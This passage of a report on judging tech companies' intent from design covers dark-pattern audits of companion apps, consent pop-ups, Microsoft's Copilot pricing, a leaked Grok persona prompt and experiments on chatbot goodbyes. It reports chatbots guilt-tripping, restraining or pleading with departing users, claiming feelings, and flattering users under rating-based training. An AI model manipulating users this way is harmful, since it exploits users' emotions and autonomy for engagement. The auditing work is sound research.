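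A design choice is also stronger evidence of intent if the company turned down an easy alternative. OpenAI could have labelled the second button "Take a break". YouTube's reminder lets viewers change how often it appears, or switch it off, from the reminder itself. A fault in how a chatbot talks is weaker evidence, because it is hard to make a chatbot less flattering without making it cold.

A third consideration is whether the company keeps the feature after complaints. The pop-up could plausibly be explained as an untested gesture in August 2025, when it was new and OpenAI was promising to tune it. That explanation becomes less plausible the longer a company keeps the same labels after someone with authority over them has read a criticism like CDT's. It becomes more likely that the company accepts the labels' effect, though not that it intended that effect from the start.

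The cost of a choice also matters. The economist Michael Spence, in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), asked how employers could learn anything from a degree even if education taught nothing useful. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. An amount of education y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive workers y/2, perhaps because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone whose education meets a certain threshold and 1 to everyone else. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, reaching it costs the less productive workers more than the 1 they would gain and the more productive workers less, so only the more productive workers get the degree and employers can tell the two groups apart.

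However expensive a feature is, it is evidence of a company's aims only if it would cost more for companies with some aims than for companies with others. A break reminder that ended long sessions would hurt a company that depends on hours of use more than one that wants people to finish a task and leave. But if most people tap "Keep chatting", the reminder costs either company almost nothing. TikTok's internal tests of its time-limit tool, which came out through state litigation, found that the tool barely reduced use.

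The reminder is even weaker evidence because OpenAI tracks return visits. A user who stops at midnight instead of one o'clock may be just as likely to come back the next day, so a company optimising for return visits could offer a sincere break reminder without losing any.

Making a statement usually takes less money and effort than building a feature. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), analysed what economists now call cheap talk, which is advice that takes no money or effort to give and that the listener can't check. In their leading example, the sender knows a number between 0 and 1. The listener wants to choose an action equal to that number, but the sender wants the action to be higher by some amount b. If b is 1/4 or more, the listener can learn nothing from the sender's messages. If b is 1/10, the sender can credibly convey only whether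 the number is above or below 0.3. The sender can convey more precise information when the two sides' interests are closer.

A company that aims to retain users would be nearly as willing as any other to say publicly that it does not want to hold people's attention, so the statement alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Making the statement falsely carries some legal risk, because the FTC can act against deceptive claims. Under the model, companies' statements can still be informative, because their interests often overlap with their users'.

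### The same behaviour under different aims

All these estimates assume something about how good the company is at getting what it wants. Economists met this difficulty in the theory of revealed preference, which infers what people prefer from what they choose. Amartya Sen objected in *Rational Fools* (1977) that one can define a person's interests so that every choice appears to serve them, and then no choice could count against the theory. Sen also noted that people sometimes act from commitment, doing what they think they ought to do even when another choice would leave them better off. Similarly, a product team might add a break reminder because the legal department insists on it. The reminder would reveal something about the company, but it wouldn't show that the product team wanted people to take breaks.

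Computer scientists ran into the problem when they tried to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell looked for the reward function, the score an agent tries to maximise, that would make its observed behaviour optimal. They found that many functions fit. A function that gives every action a score of zero always fits, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

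Ng and Russell assumed that the agent was competent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They split an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because one possible planner produces the behaviour whatever the reward function is.

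The break reminder's design could mean that OpenAI wants people to keep chatting and is good at getting them to, or that it wants them to take breaks and is bad at designing buttons. OpenAI could even want nothing and be following a fixed routine. Watching the company for longer would not show which explanation is right, because each can be constructed to predict the same behaviour in every situation the company might face.

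Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, also fails. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and by this measure some absurd explanations are among the simplest. Reversing the goal barely lengthens the program. For example, a company that wants users to leave and always picks the worst way to drive them away behaves exactly like a company that wants them to stay and always picks the best way to keep them. The argument requires a "reasonable" programming language, and they admit that nobody has settled what that means.

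No investigator would take the idea of a self-defeating company seriously, and Armstrong and Mindermann don't suggest that anyone should. They argue that people rule it out using assumptions they bring to the evidence, and that people often agree about how irrational others are because they share those assumptions. The theorem also applies to internal documents, since writing an email is behaviour too, but with ordinary assumptions about honesty and competence, investigators can infer much more from those documents than from one design choice.

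The investigator should state what they assume about the company's competence. The worked example gave a well-meaning designer a 10 per cent chance of producing OpenAI's buttons. That figure could be the average of two equally likely cases, an 18 per cent chance if the company doesn't test its pop-ups and a 2 per cent chance if it does. If the investigator then learns that OpenAI tested this pop-up and saw how people used the buttons, the figure drops to 2 per cent. If the 40 per cent for a retention aim stays the same, the likelihood ratio in favour of that aim rises from 4 to 20, and an untested gesture is ruled out as an explanation. One fact about how the company works can therefore matter more than several further features of the product.

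### "The purpose of a system is what it does"

The management theorist Stafford Beer proposed avoiding the problem by not asking about intentions. Quality Digest quotes his view that a good observer "will impute the purpose of the system from its actions", and that there is no point in claiming a purpose that the system consistently fails to achieve. In his University of Valladolid lecture *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) called the maxim a "basic dictum". A stronger form has since become popular. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, recommends starting from the assumption that a system's results are precisely what it was designed to produce.

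The blogger Scott Alexander attacked the maxim that "the purpose of a system is what it does" in 2025, then answered readers' defences of it in *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*. One of his examples is a cancer hospital that cures about two-thirds of its patients. If that were its purpose, the hospital would welcome a proposal to bring a cure rate of 70 per cent back down to two-thirds. In fact, it would dismiss whoever suggested this, and would adopt any cheap way of curing more patients. Alexander also complains that people who use the maxim tend to pick whichever effect they dislike most and call it the purpose. Emitting carbon dioxide, for example, is not the purpose of the New York bus system, even though the buses emit a great deal of it.

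These objections refute the strong version. If a system's results were always its purpose, no company could ever fail at anything, and we would have to assign zero probability to the explanation that the pop-up was an untested gesture before even looking at it.

Some of the replies defend a more modest claim. The most popular reading among Alexander's commenters was that when a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider whether it is succeeding at another. Alexander agrees, but thinks the slogan rules out any other possibility. Reddy, in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*, distinguishes a system's goal from its purpose, so that an army whose goal is to win wars might in practice exist to give certain elites status. Alexander regards the two words as synonyms. Investigators can follow Alexander's usage and still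 make Reddy's distinction by saying that the army's goal is victory and its effect is to confer status.

Another commenter, Rob, argues that anyone who keeps a system going once its results are known has tacitly accepted those results, and can no longer claim that its "real" purpose is something else. The claim about acceptance seems right, at least when the people in charge could change the system, but the claim about purpose goes too far. A city that keeps its buses running has accepted the emissions, but it would still prefer buses without them. Beer's maxim is useful for recognising which results people have accepted, but it is an unreliable way to find out what they are aiming for.

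Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a better test for aims, based on the Catholic principle of double effect. Her test is whether the system would switch if it could get the good result without the bad one. Like Bratman's comparison of the two bombers, it depends on what would happen if circumstances changed. Alexander found this interesting but worried about who "the system" is. If a charity's board and donors would happily stop paying its chief executive, but the chief executive would not want that, the question has no single answer. Here too, the investigator can look to whoever has the authority to ship the feature.

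Sargeant's test gives different predictions for the break reminder depending on the team's aim. If OpenAI tried "Take a break" on the second button and found that more people stopped, a team that wanted to protect users' wellbeing would adopt the new label, while a team that wanted to retain users would find a reason to keep the old one. A team that only wanted to make a gesture would probably never have tried the new label.

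OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), published in July, said that teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT would get the reminders more often, with encouragement to "pause and step away". OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version for teenagers, launched the next month, that kept the reminders. OpenAI is somewhat more likely to have made these choices if it wants young users to stop than if it wants them to continue. But Florida had sued over ChatGPT's effects on teenagers six weeks before the July announcement, and a company with any of the three aims would then have had reason to do something visible about breaks.

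## Recording defaults, friction and payment prompts

Much of the argument about ChatGPT's break reminder rested on one picture that OpenAI published. A picture doesn't show what happens after the user taps a button, and an auditor who collects only striking screenshots ends up with a biased sample. A walkthrough audit helps with both problems. Someone uses the product from sign-up to cancellation, following a fixed script and recording the screen. Other people then note every pattern they find in the recording. The audit of Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi by Rauh and colleagues is a good model, partly because they published the questions they asked as well as the counts.

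### How to run a walkthrough

The Dublin team started with a list of more than 130 companion apps. They kept those that focus on simulating relationships and let users customise a character, then took the five with the most users. Choosing by popularity protects auditors from being accused of picking the worst offenders.

They installed the apps on factory-reset phones and opened accounts that nobody could trace to a researcher. For voice features, they played computer-generated speech instead of using their own voices. They did this partly for privacy, and a clean phone also makes the results easier to interpret because the app has no personal history to tailor its prompts to.

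In each round, a single researcher played the user and treated every app as similarly as possible. The researcher created an account and one character, then explored what a free user can reach by sending a few messages, trying the memory and image features, opening every setting, and looking around the shops and mini-games. After that, the researcher bought a little in-app currency and then a subscription, tried the paid features, and followed the steps to cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, and then reopened it and sent a message.

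The order of steps matters because an auditor who subscribes on the first day won't see how the app treats people who keep declining to pay. An auditor who never cancels may also miss offers the company makes only to people who are leaving.

For each pattern, the annotators filled in a form with the time in the recording, the part of the screen, and answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether a choice that should reasonably be there was missing or whether one option was more prominent than another. An annotator who answered yes also had to describe or quote what was on the screen, so anyone with the recording can check the entry.

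Everyone on the team annotated the sign-up recordings to learn the method. They then revised the form, dropping questions that had produced few or no annotations, rewording unclear ones and adding sections on topics such as human-like design. Two people independently annotated the rest of each app, then met to compare their annotations. Revising a form after seeing some of the data is reasonable in a new field, but it fits the form to these apps. An auditor who wants to compare the same product next year should settle the questions first and keep them the same.

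### What the Dublin team counted

The team sorted dark patterns into information flow (what an app tells users and when), choice architecture, and a catch-all third type. The table's last row gives the number of entries that annotators still disagreed about after comparing notes.

| App | Information flow | Choice architecture | Other dark patterns | All dark patterns | Anthropomorphic features | Stereotypes and erotica |
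|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 | 25 | 4 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Total | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 | 171 | 55 |
| Disputed | 4 | 8 | 11 | 23 | 5 | 3 |

The team also logged 65 performance problems, of which 33 were bugs, 25 came from weak text or image models, and 7 could have been either. (With these, the categories add up to 567 entries, although the paper gives the total as 575.)

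Most of the information-flow patterns involved important information that was missing (28 cases) or unclear (26). Only 7 statements were plainly false, 5 of them in Replika. Several apps obscured what costs money. HiWaifu, for example, listed features as free but mentioned in the small print that users would have to pay after a certain point.

Just over half of the choice-architecture patterns were asymmetric presentation, and about two-thirds of those involved buttons, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a small "X". Other payment prompts depended on timing. Paradot displayed a message that it was creating memories, then showed an upgrade pitch when the user tapped to see them. Linky gave out its daily reward of in-app currency on the subscription screen, so users collecting it were likely to see the subscription options too.

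The dark pattern totals range only from 50 to 63, and they don't show which company was trying hardest to exploit its users. A bigger app has more screens on which to find dark patterns. Nomi has no games, levels or shop and still produced 50 entries, so it may well have more per screen than Linky, which has many extra features. The details are more useful to an investigator than the totals. Of the 19 cases in which a reasonable choice was missing, 11 were in Replika, and an investigator could ask someone at the company about each of them.

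A problem can also matter a great deal even if it was recorded only a few times. Only five entries concerned bad defaults, one for each app, but a default affects everyone who doesn't change it. These included notifications turned on from the start, public profiles, and a paid chat model that the app selected even though free ones were available. In Paradot's customisation shop, white skin tones cost more than any others. The recording proves the price, and one instance is enough to justify asking who set it and why.

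Annotators disputed about 6 per cent of entries overall but 12 per cent of the "other" dark patterns, where the form required only a description. Many of these disputes were about degree, for example at what point an in-app advertisement or a reward for inviting friends becomes manipulative. They also disagreed about whether a picture of a brain was too human-like for a feature called "memory". Disputed entries are poor evidence of intent, because if two people who have spent weeks on the subject can't agree that a feature is a problem, a designer could easily have approved it in good faith.

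The team used pairs mainly to miss less, and did not aim for full agreement. The disputes that remained after discussion do not measure how often two people working alone would spot the same thing.

As a check, the team collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the apps. For each app and type of pattern, a text-matching program retrieved the 20 reviews closest to a written description of the pattern, and the team counted how many were relevant. For dark patterns, they searched only reviews with one to three stars. On average, 5.5 of the 20 concerned information flow and 6.2 concerned choice architecture, compared with 13.6 for performance problems. Linky had the most complaints about stereotypes and erotica, which matches the audit.

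These figures don't show what proportion of users had a problem, because the program searched for relevant reviews. They also probably understate dark patterns, because people often don't notice them and the descriptions used terms like "choice architecture", which rarely appear in angry reviews. The check shows that some users complained about the same things the auditors saw, but an absence of complaints would not have shown that an app was free of dark patterns.

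The audit has other limits. It shows what the apps presented in November 2025 to a new Android user registered as a man who wanted to talk to women. That profile may have affected how much erotica appeared. The sessions were too short to reach the higher levels of the apps' games or to test long-term memory. A few messages can show that a character is able to say something, but not how often it does. Nobody measured how the designs affected users. Walkthroughs are meant to show how a design encourages people to use it, so they are better suited to questions about the company than about harm.

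### A catalogue of what to look for

An auditor writing a form for chatbots can start from the 37 patterns that Joshi and colleagues describe for CDT. They arrange them in five groups:

- **Data and memory:** sharing data by default, for example, or making an account hard to delete.
- **Misleading information:** a chatbot that says it is a therapist or overstates what it can do.
- **Engagement at the expense of autonomy:** prolonged conversations, games and unpredictable rewards.
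- **False social and emotional connection:** simulated vulnerability, or emotional language that the user didn't ask for.
- **Coercive monetisation:** teasers, pressured selling, bait-and-switch offers and unclear advertising.

A single walkthrough is enough to document most patterns in the data and monetisation groups, since they usually involve settings, prices and buttons. Documenting patterns that arise from a model's behaviour takes repeated conversations.

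The catalogue lists 37 kinds of pattern that Joshi and colleagues consider possible, based on earlier research and not on a survey of products. A particular chatbot might have two of them or thirty. Joshi and colleagues call the effects on users hypothetical, but in their summary they sometimes go further, for instance by saying that chatbots "frequently employ" defaults that maximise data collection. That may be true, but a literature review with illustrations can't establish it. The Dublin counts come closer to measuring how common such patterns are, though they cover only five apps.

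### Counting the steps

Auditors can measure how asymmetric a design is by counting, from the same screen, every action needed to accept what the company proposes and every action needed to refuse it or leave. The FTC did this in its case over Amazon Prime, alleging that cancelling took six clicks across four pages.

The table below applies the count to two decisions about AI. The steps for Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, come from BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. Those for Microsoft 365 come from *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, a press release from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC).

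| Decision | Steps to accept | Steps to refuse | Where the user can find the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Anthropic train on chats (2025 pop-up) | 1: tap "Accept" | 2: switch off the toggle, tap "Accept" | On the same pop-up |
| Withdraw that permission later | 0: do nothing | At least 2: open the privacy settings, switch off the toggle | In the settings |
| Renew Microsoft 365 with Copilot at a higher price (Australia) | 0: do nothing | At least 3: open the subscriptions page, select "Cancel subscription", choose the old plan | Inside the cancellation process |

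Reporting both numbers is better than reporting a ratio, which is meaningless when accepting takes no steps. The last column is included because the count doesn't measure whether people know which steps to take. A Microsoft customer could keep Word at the old price in only three clicks, but had to start by cancelling the subscription, which few people would think to do.

The count also leaves out size, colour and incentives. Linky users had to change at least four settings on two screens to stop its notifications, and the app rewarded them with its own currency for turning notifications on. An auditor should record both the number of settings and the reward.

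Some asymmetry is harmless. Deleting ten years of photographs, for example, should take longer than keeping them. It helps to compare opposite decisions in the same product, such as how long it takes to subscribe and how long it takes to cancel.

### What a default proves

A default shows what a company does with users who take no action. If users can change the setting, the default also shows that the company could offer the alternative. It doesn't prove that users would have chosen differently if asked, or that the company hoped they wouldn't notice the setting.

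Many settings need a starting value, so a default is not suspicious in itself. A company that stores each user's setting can count how many people never change it. If the company leaves the default alone for a year, it has probably accepted the result.

A default that many companies share is weak evidence about any one of them, because each may simply be following its competitors. For example, Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports a study which found that six leading US companies feed users' conversations back into their models, some without offering any way to opt out. A change of default is more informative, because somebody had to reconsider the question and decide differently.

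### Anthropic and training on chats

Anthropic made such a change in August 2025. Before then, it trained Claude on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, according to *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025). The new privacy policy allowed it to use the chats unless the user opted out. The change covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business, government or education accounts.

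Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October to accept the new terms and decide whether to allow training on their data. After that date, they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic would keep their data for five years if they allowed training and for 30 days if they didn't.

Existing users saw a pop-up headed "Updates to Consumer Terms and Policies" with a big black "Accept" button. According to Techyes, the training permission was in smaller print below the button, next to a toggle already set to "On". The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* argued that this layout encouraged people to accept without thinking.

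Anthropic said the data would make future models better at skills such as coding and reasoning. It also said the data would help it detect scams and abuse while flagging fewer harmless conversations, and that users were "always in control of this setting".

Anthropic said it wanted more chats to train on, so we don't need to infer that from the pop-up. It is harder to tell whether it wanted people to agree without noticing. Several facts count against that. Anthropic put the toggle on the same screen as the "Accept" button, emailed users about the update and let them change their minds later. If it had wanted to hide the change, it could have updated the policy and left the toggle in a menu.

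But Anthropic was going to require a selection from everyone anyway, so it didn't need a default. It could have offered two equal buttons, "Allow" and "Don't allow", and either answer would have taken one tap. A company that cared only about getting an informed answer would probably have done that. A company that wanted as much data as users would tolerate would have had good reason to prefer the toggle, but so might a team that was adding a setting to an ordinary terms-of-service pop-up. The design is fair evidence that Anthropic accepted getting permission from some people who hadn't read the question, and weaker evidence that it aimed to. Anthropic's own figures on how many people switched the toggle off, and on any other layouts it tried, would be much more informative.

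The policy was still in place in 2026. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026), updated in March, says that the company will use chats if "you choose to allow us". That wording covers both users who considered the choice and users who tapped the black button without reading. The page also says that Anthropic may use conversations flagged for safety review, including to train the models its safeguards team uses, and that it doesn't use incognito chats to improve Claude even when the setting is on. An auditor who recorded only the toggle would miss both exceptions. In September, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) still included Claude.

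### Microsoft and the plan without Copilot

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family versions of Microsoft 365 in Australia. The annual price rose from A$109 to A$159 for a Personal plan and from A$139 to A$179 for a Family plan. Microsoft emailed about 2.7 million subscribers whose plans renewed automatically, and sent another email a week before each renewal. According to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which opened the regulator's court case, the emails said the new price would apply unless the subscriber cancelled.

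Subscribers could also move to a "Classic" plan, which had no Copilot and cost the same as before. Microsoft didn't mention this plan in its emails, its announcement or the pages where it sold the bundles. Subscribers saw the offer only after they had started to cancel. The ACCC learned of it largely from consumers who had found it that way, and also drew on Reddit discussions. A walkthrough would have found the plan too, but only if the script included cancellation.

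The ACCC alleges that the communications were misleading and that Microsoft deliberately hid the Classic plan to get more people onto Copilot, knowing that many were sceptical of it. The emails and the cancellation page may be enough to prove the first allegation. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Maddocks, explains that Australian courts consider the overall impression a message gives an ordinary, reasonable consumer. The allegation of purpose is harder to support. The ACCC attached the announcement and the two emails to its statement but no internal documents, so the public evidence of purpose is mostly the design.

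Microsoft (2025) apologised ten days after the ACCC filed its case. It said it could have explained the plan without AI more clearly to all subscribers, "not just to those who opted to cancel", and offered to refund the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched by the end of the year. Microsoft conceded much about the effect of its emails but did not say why it wrote them that way.

In its defence, Microsoft admits that the emails and the announcement left out the Classic plan. It argues that software subscribers expect their product to keep changing, and that Classic was a "retention offer", a temporary and inferior product for people about to leave. It adds that the emails told people how to manage their subscriptions, and that a January 2025 blog post said existing subscribers could switch to Classic for a limited time.

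The blog post is the best evidence against deliberate concealment, since a company determined to hide a plan would hardly announce it. But the ACCC gives the example of a subscriber whose final renewal email, received in April 2025, three months after the post, still didn't mention Classic. Microsoft had already described the plan publicly, so it could easily have added a sentence about it to the email.

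Calling Classic a retention offer only partly helps Microsoft. Companies usually save such offers for customers who are leaving, because they would lose money by giving them to customers willing to pay full price. If Classic was a retention offer, Microsoft presumably meant most subscribers to renew without seeing it, which is close to the ACCC's account of what Microsoft did. Microsoft could have been trying to protect revenue rather than spread Copilot, and the design fits both motives equally well. Maddocks expects Microsoft to struggle to persuade the court that it didn't need to tell subscribers about Classic.

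The Federal Court had not ruled by late July 2026, when Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened its own investigation into whether Microsoft's messages before renewal misled customers there. British subscribers had received Copilot at no extra cost until their current term ended, when Microsoft automatically moved them to a more expensive plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. The CMA's *Microsoft* (2026) says the CMA has made no finding and will give an update by the end of the year. New Zealand's Commerce Commission decided not to investigate Consumer NZ's complaint about the same practice.

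## Testing human-like and conversation-prolonging behaviour

Like Microsoft's renewal emails and Anthropic's pop-up, chatbot apps contain fixed wording that somebody wrote and approved. In 2025, Character.AI's account-deletion dialogue warned people that they would lose their chats, their memories and "the love that we shared", as Shen, Huang and colleagues record in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026). That phrase is good evidence about the company because someone chose it for the moment when a user tries to leave.

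A similar phrase from one of the app's characters would be weaker evidence, because the model might answer the same goodbye differently a minute later. An auditor therefore has to measure how often the behaviour occurs and then work out which of the company's decisions produced it.

Companies' intent was easier to infer from older voice assistants. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a paper by five Google DeepMind researchers, notes that designers wrote by hand the jokes and friendly remarks that gave assistants like Siri and Alexa their personalities.

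### The layers behind a reply

The table lists the layers that shape what a chatbot tells its users, from the most directly chosen to the least.

| Layer | What the company chooses | Evidence that ties a behaviour to this layer |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | Buttons, fixed messages, names, voices, typing icons | Every user gets the same thing, and it is in the app's own code |
| System prompt | Instructions that come before the conversation | The text of the prompt; the behaviour fades when the same model runs without it |
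| Fine-tuning data | Example conversations for the model to imitate | The examples themselves; the behaviour persists without a prompt but is absent before fine-tuning |
| Reward signal | Which replies score well in training | Replies with the behaviour score higher, and it becomes more common as training goes on |
| Habits nobody asked for | Only whether to release the model and whether to correct it | The behaviour exists before fine-tuning, or no instruction, example or reward explains it |

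Outsiders can often investigate the first two layers. Many companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets other software use the model, usually without the consumer app's system prompt. An auditor can hold the same conversation through the API and the app. If the chatbot pleads with departing users only in the app, the likely cause is the system prompt or something else the app adds, such as stored memories.

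An experiment by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, shows that a sentence or two of instructions hidden from users can make the same model behave very differently. GPT-4o helped people plan a trip to Paris and prepare a presentation, with instructions to include a dark pattern at certain turns. One instruction required the model to claim a memory or physical sensation, such as remembering the smell of bread. Two people coded a sample of the replies without knowing which ones had such instructions. Each found a dark pattern in 88 per cent of the replies with a manipulative instruction and in 2 per cent of those without.

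The next two layers, fine-tuning and the reward signal, are harder for outsiders to examine. They can sometimes compare a model before and after fine-tuning if the company publishes both versions. The reward signal is usually visible only to the company. The public knows that user ratings contributed to ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 because OpenAI disclosed it.

The last layer exists because language models learn to predict the next word in text written mostly by people, who constantly write about their feelings and experiences. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that human-like language can be an unintended result of this training. They also point out that developers can change a model's behaviour across all conversations at once. A company that knows about a behaviour and doesn't change it has therefore accepted it.

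In their report for CDT, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that dark patterns may emerge from a chatbot's behaviour without any designer intending to deceive, and may persist despite a company's attempts to remove them. But they argue that differences between platforms indicate that design choices often contribute to these patterns.

That reply is a convincing argument that companies can control whether a chatbot pleads with people to stay. If one company's chatbot pleads and another's lets people leave, pleading is not an unavoidable feature of language models. The reply is less convincing about intent, because the company whose chatbot pleads may never have considered the alternative. It may have licensed a different model, or never checked how its chatbot responds to goodbyes.

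### A leaked prompt: xAI's Ani

A system prompt is unusually direct evidence because in it the company describes how the chatbot should behave, and some companies publish theirs. Anthropic's published prompt for Claude 4, from May 2025, tells the model to try not to ask more than one question per reply in general conversation. Someone at Anthropic had evidently thought about how often a chatbot should ask for a response, though the prompt doesn't show how well the model complies.

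In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released two companions for its chatbot Grok, including Ani, which a Euronews headline cited by *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) called "an anime girlfriend". Users soon circulated what they said was Ani's leaked system prompt, which described the character as the user's girlfriend, madly in love, codependent and extremely jealous.

Text that users coax out of a chatbot is not reliable by itself, since a model can invent plausible instructions when asked for them. Stronger evidence came in August 2025, when 404 Media reported that Grok's website was exposing the prompts for several of its personas, including Ani. Their appearance there is the basis for treating them as authentic, because a prompt on the company's website has a much clearer origin than one a chatbot recites.

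An investigator should still save the page and the network traffic, ask someone else to retrieve the same text from another account, and compare it with the version already in circulation. The investigator should then test whether the product behaves as the prompt describes. For example, they could mention dinner with a friend to Ani and to Grok's ordinary assistant, many times each, and count the jealous replies. If Ani also reproduces odd details from the prompt, the prompt is unlikely to be a forgery.

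If the text is genuine, someone asked for Ani's jealousy, so it isn't just a habit the model picked up from romantic fiction. The prompt gives no reason. Some customers may enjoy a jealous character in a romantic drama, and the instruction to be jealous doesn't amount to telling Ani to stop people leaving, though whoever wrote it could easily have foreseen clingy goodbyes. Ani's appearance is separate evidence, from the interface layer. Joshi and colleagues cite xAI as an example of a platform with glamorised and hypersexualised default characters, which they consider a problem if the company uses that attraction to prolong conversations or sell services.

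A company can also rewrite a prompt in minutes, so the investigator should record the date of a leaked prompt and not assume that the same instructions applied a month earlier.

### How to run a conversational test

When no prompt is available, the auditor has to rely on the chatbot's replies. A good test fixes in advance what the user will type and when. A script for testing whether a companion app discourages people from leaving might include several ordinary exchanges and then a goodbye. The auditor should also run conversations that continue without a goodbye, to check whether the character says things like "I need you" throughout or only when the user tries to leave.

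Each run needs a new account or at least a fresh conversation, so that the chatbot's memory of one run doesn't affect the next. The test also needs many runs. If a chatbot pleads with users to stay in one out of eight goodbyes, an auditor who says goodbye ten times has about a one-in-four chance of never seeing a plea. After 200 goodbyes without a plea, the true rate is probably below 1.5 per cent.

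Someone then has to grade the replies, ideally without knowing which product they came from. "Too human" is a poor category for this, because graders will draw the line in different places. Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, offer a draft scale with four levels:

- **Level 0:** the system makes no claim to human-likeness or to goals of its own.
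- **Level 1:** it has human-like features but is open about being a machine.
- **Level 2:** it implies that it has goals of its own and doesn't correct users who believe this.
- **Level 3:** it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

The scale describes what the system claims but does not show whether the designer intended those claims. Babel and colleagues observe that designers often treat human-likeness as a "nice to have" feature without considering its effect on users.

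Two graders should label the same replies independently, so that the auditor can check how well they agree. The percentage of matching labels can be misleading. If flattery is rare, two graders who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time, even if they never identify the same flattering reply. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

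For 90.7 per cent of the sampled replies, the two coders in the Paris experiment agreed on whether a dark pattern was present. Given how often each answered "yes", they would have agreed on about 57 per cent by chance. Kappa was therefore 0.78, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language models can grade far more replies than people can, but the auditor has to check their grades against human labels. It is also sensible to use a grading model from a different company than the one being tested.

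### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

The best-known test of this kind is *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025). The researchers first found that nearly a quarter of users on three companion apps say goodbye before they leave, which made that moment worth studying. They then ran 200 conversations on each of six apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye chosen at random from a prepared list, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. Two people coded the replies and agreed almost perfectly.

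| App | Manipulative replies out of 200 | Rate | How the researchers started new conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59.0% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Talkie | 114 | 57.0% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Replika | 62 | 31.0% | New profiles |
| Character.AI | 53 | 26.5% | Popular characters, picked at random |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% | API |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% | API |

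The often-quoted average of 37 per cent leaves out Flourish. The average across all six apps is 31 per cent. The gap between PolyBuzz and Chai is much too large to be due to chance, but chance could easily explain the gap between Replika and Character.AI.

Flourish, which focuses on mental health and wellbeing, shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressing them to stay. De Freitas and colleagues take this as support for their assumption that design intent influences how an app behaves. The result is consistent with that assumption, but Flourish is only one app. The two apps with the lowest rates were also the two tested through an API, so either rate may be too low if the API left out something the ordinary app adds. On Character.AI, users create the characters, so some of the clinginess may come from a description that a fan wrote. The researchers say it is still unclear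 whether the behaviour comes from optimisation, prompting or fine-tuning, and whether the designers know how common it is.

The researchers also tested how the replies affect users. In one experiment, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4 for the study, sent a goodbye, and received either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, among other things, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table shows these results alongside how common each tactic was in the audit.

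| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something worth staying for | 16% | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13% | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 48 |
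| Claim of emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 70 |

(Another 3 per cent of manipulative replies in the audit ignored the goodbye. The researchers did not test that tactic, and some replies used more than one.)

Every tactic kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did, but not because they enjoyed it. Much of the effect of the hint "before you go, I want to say one more thing" came from curiosity, while the other tactics worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people kept writing after a manipulative reply. In about three-quarters of them, the person said again that they were leaving.

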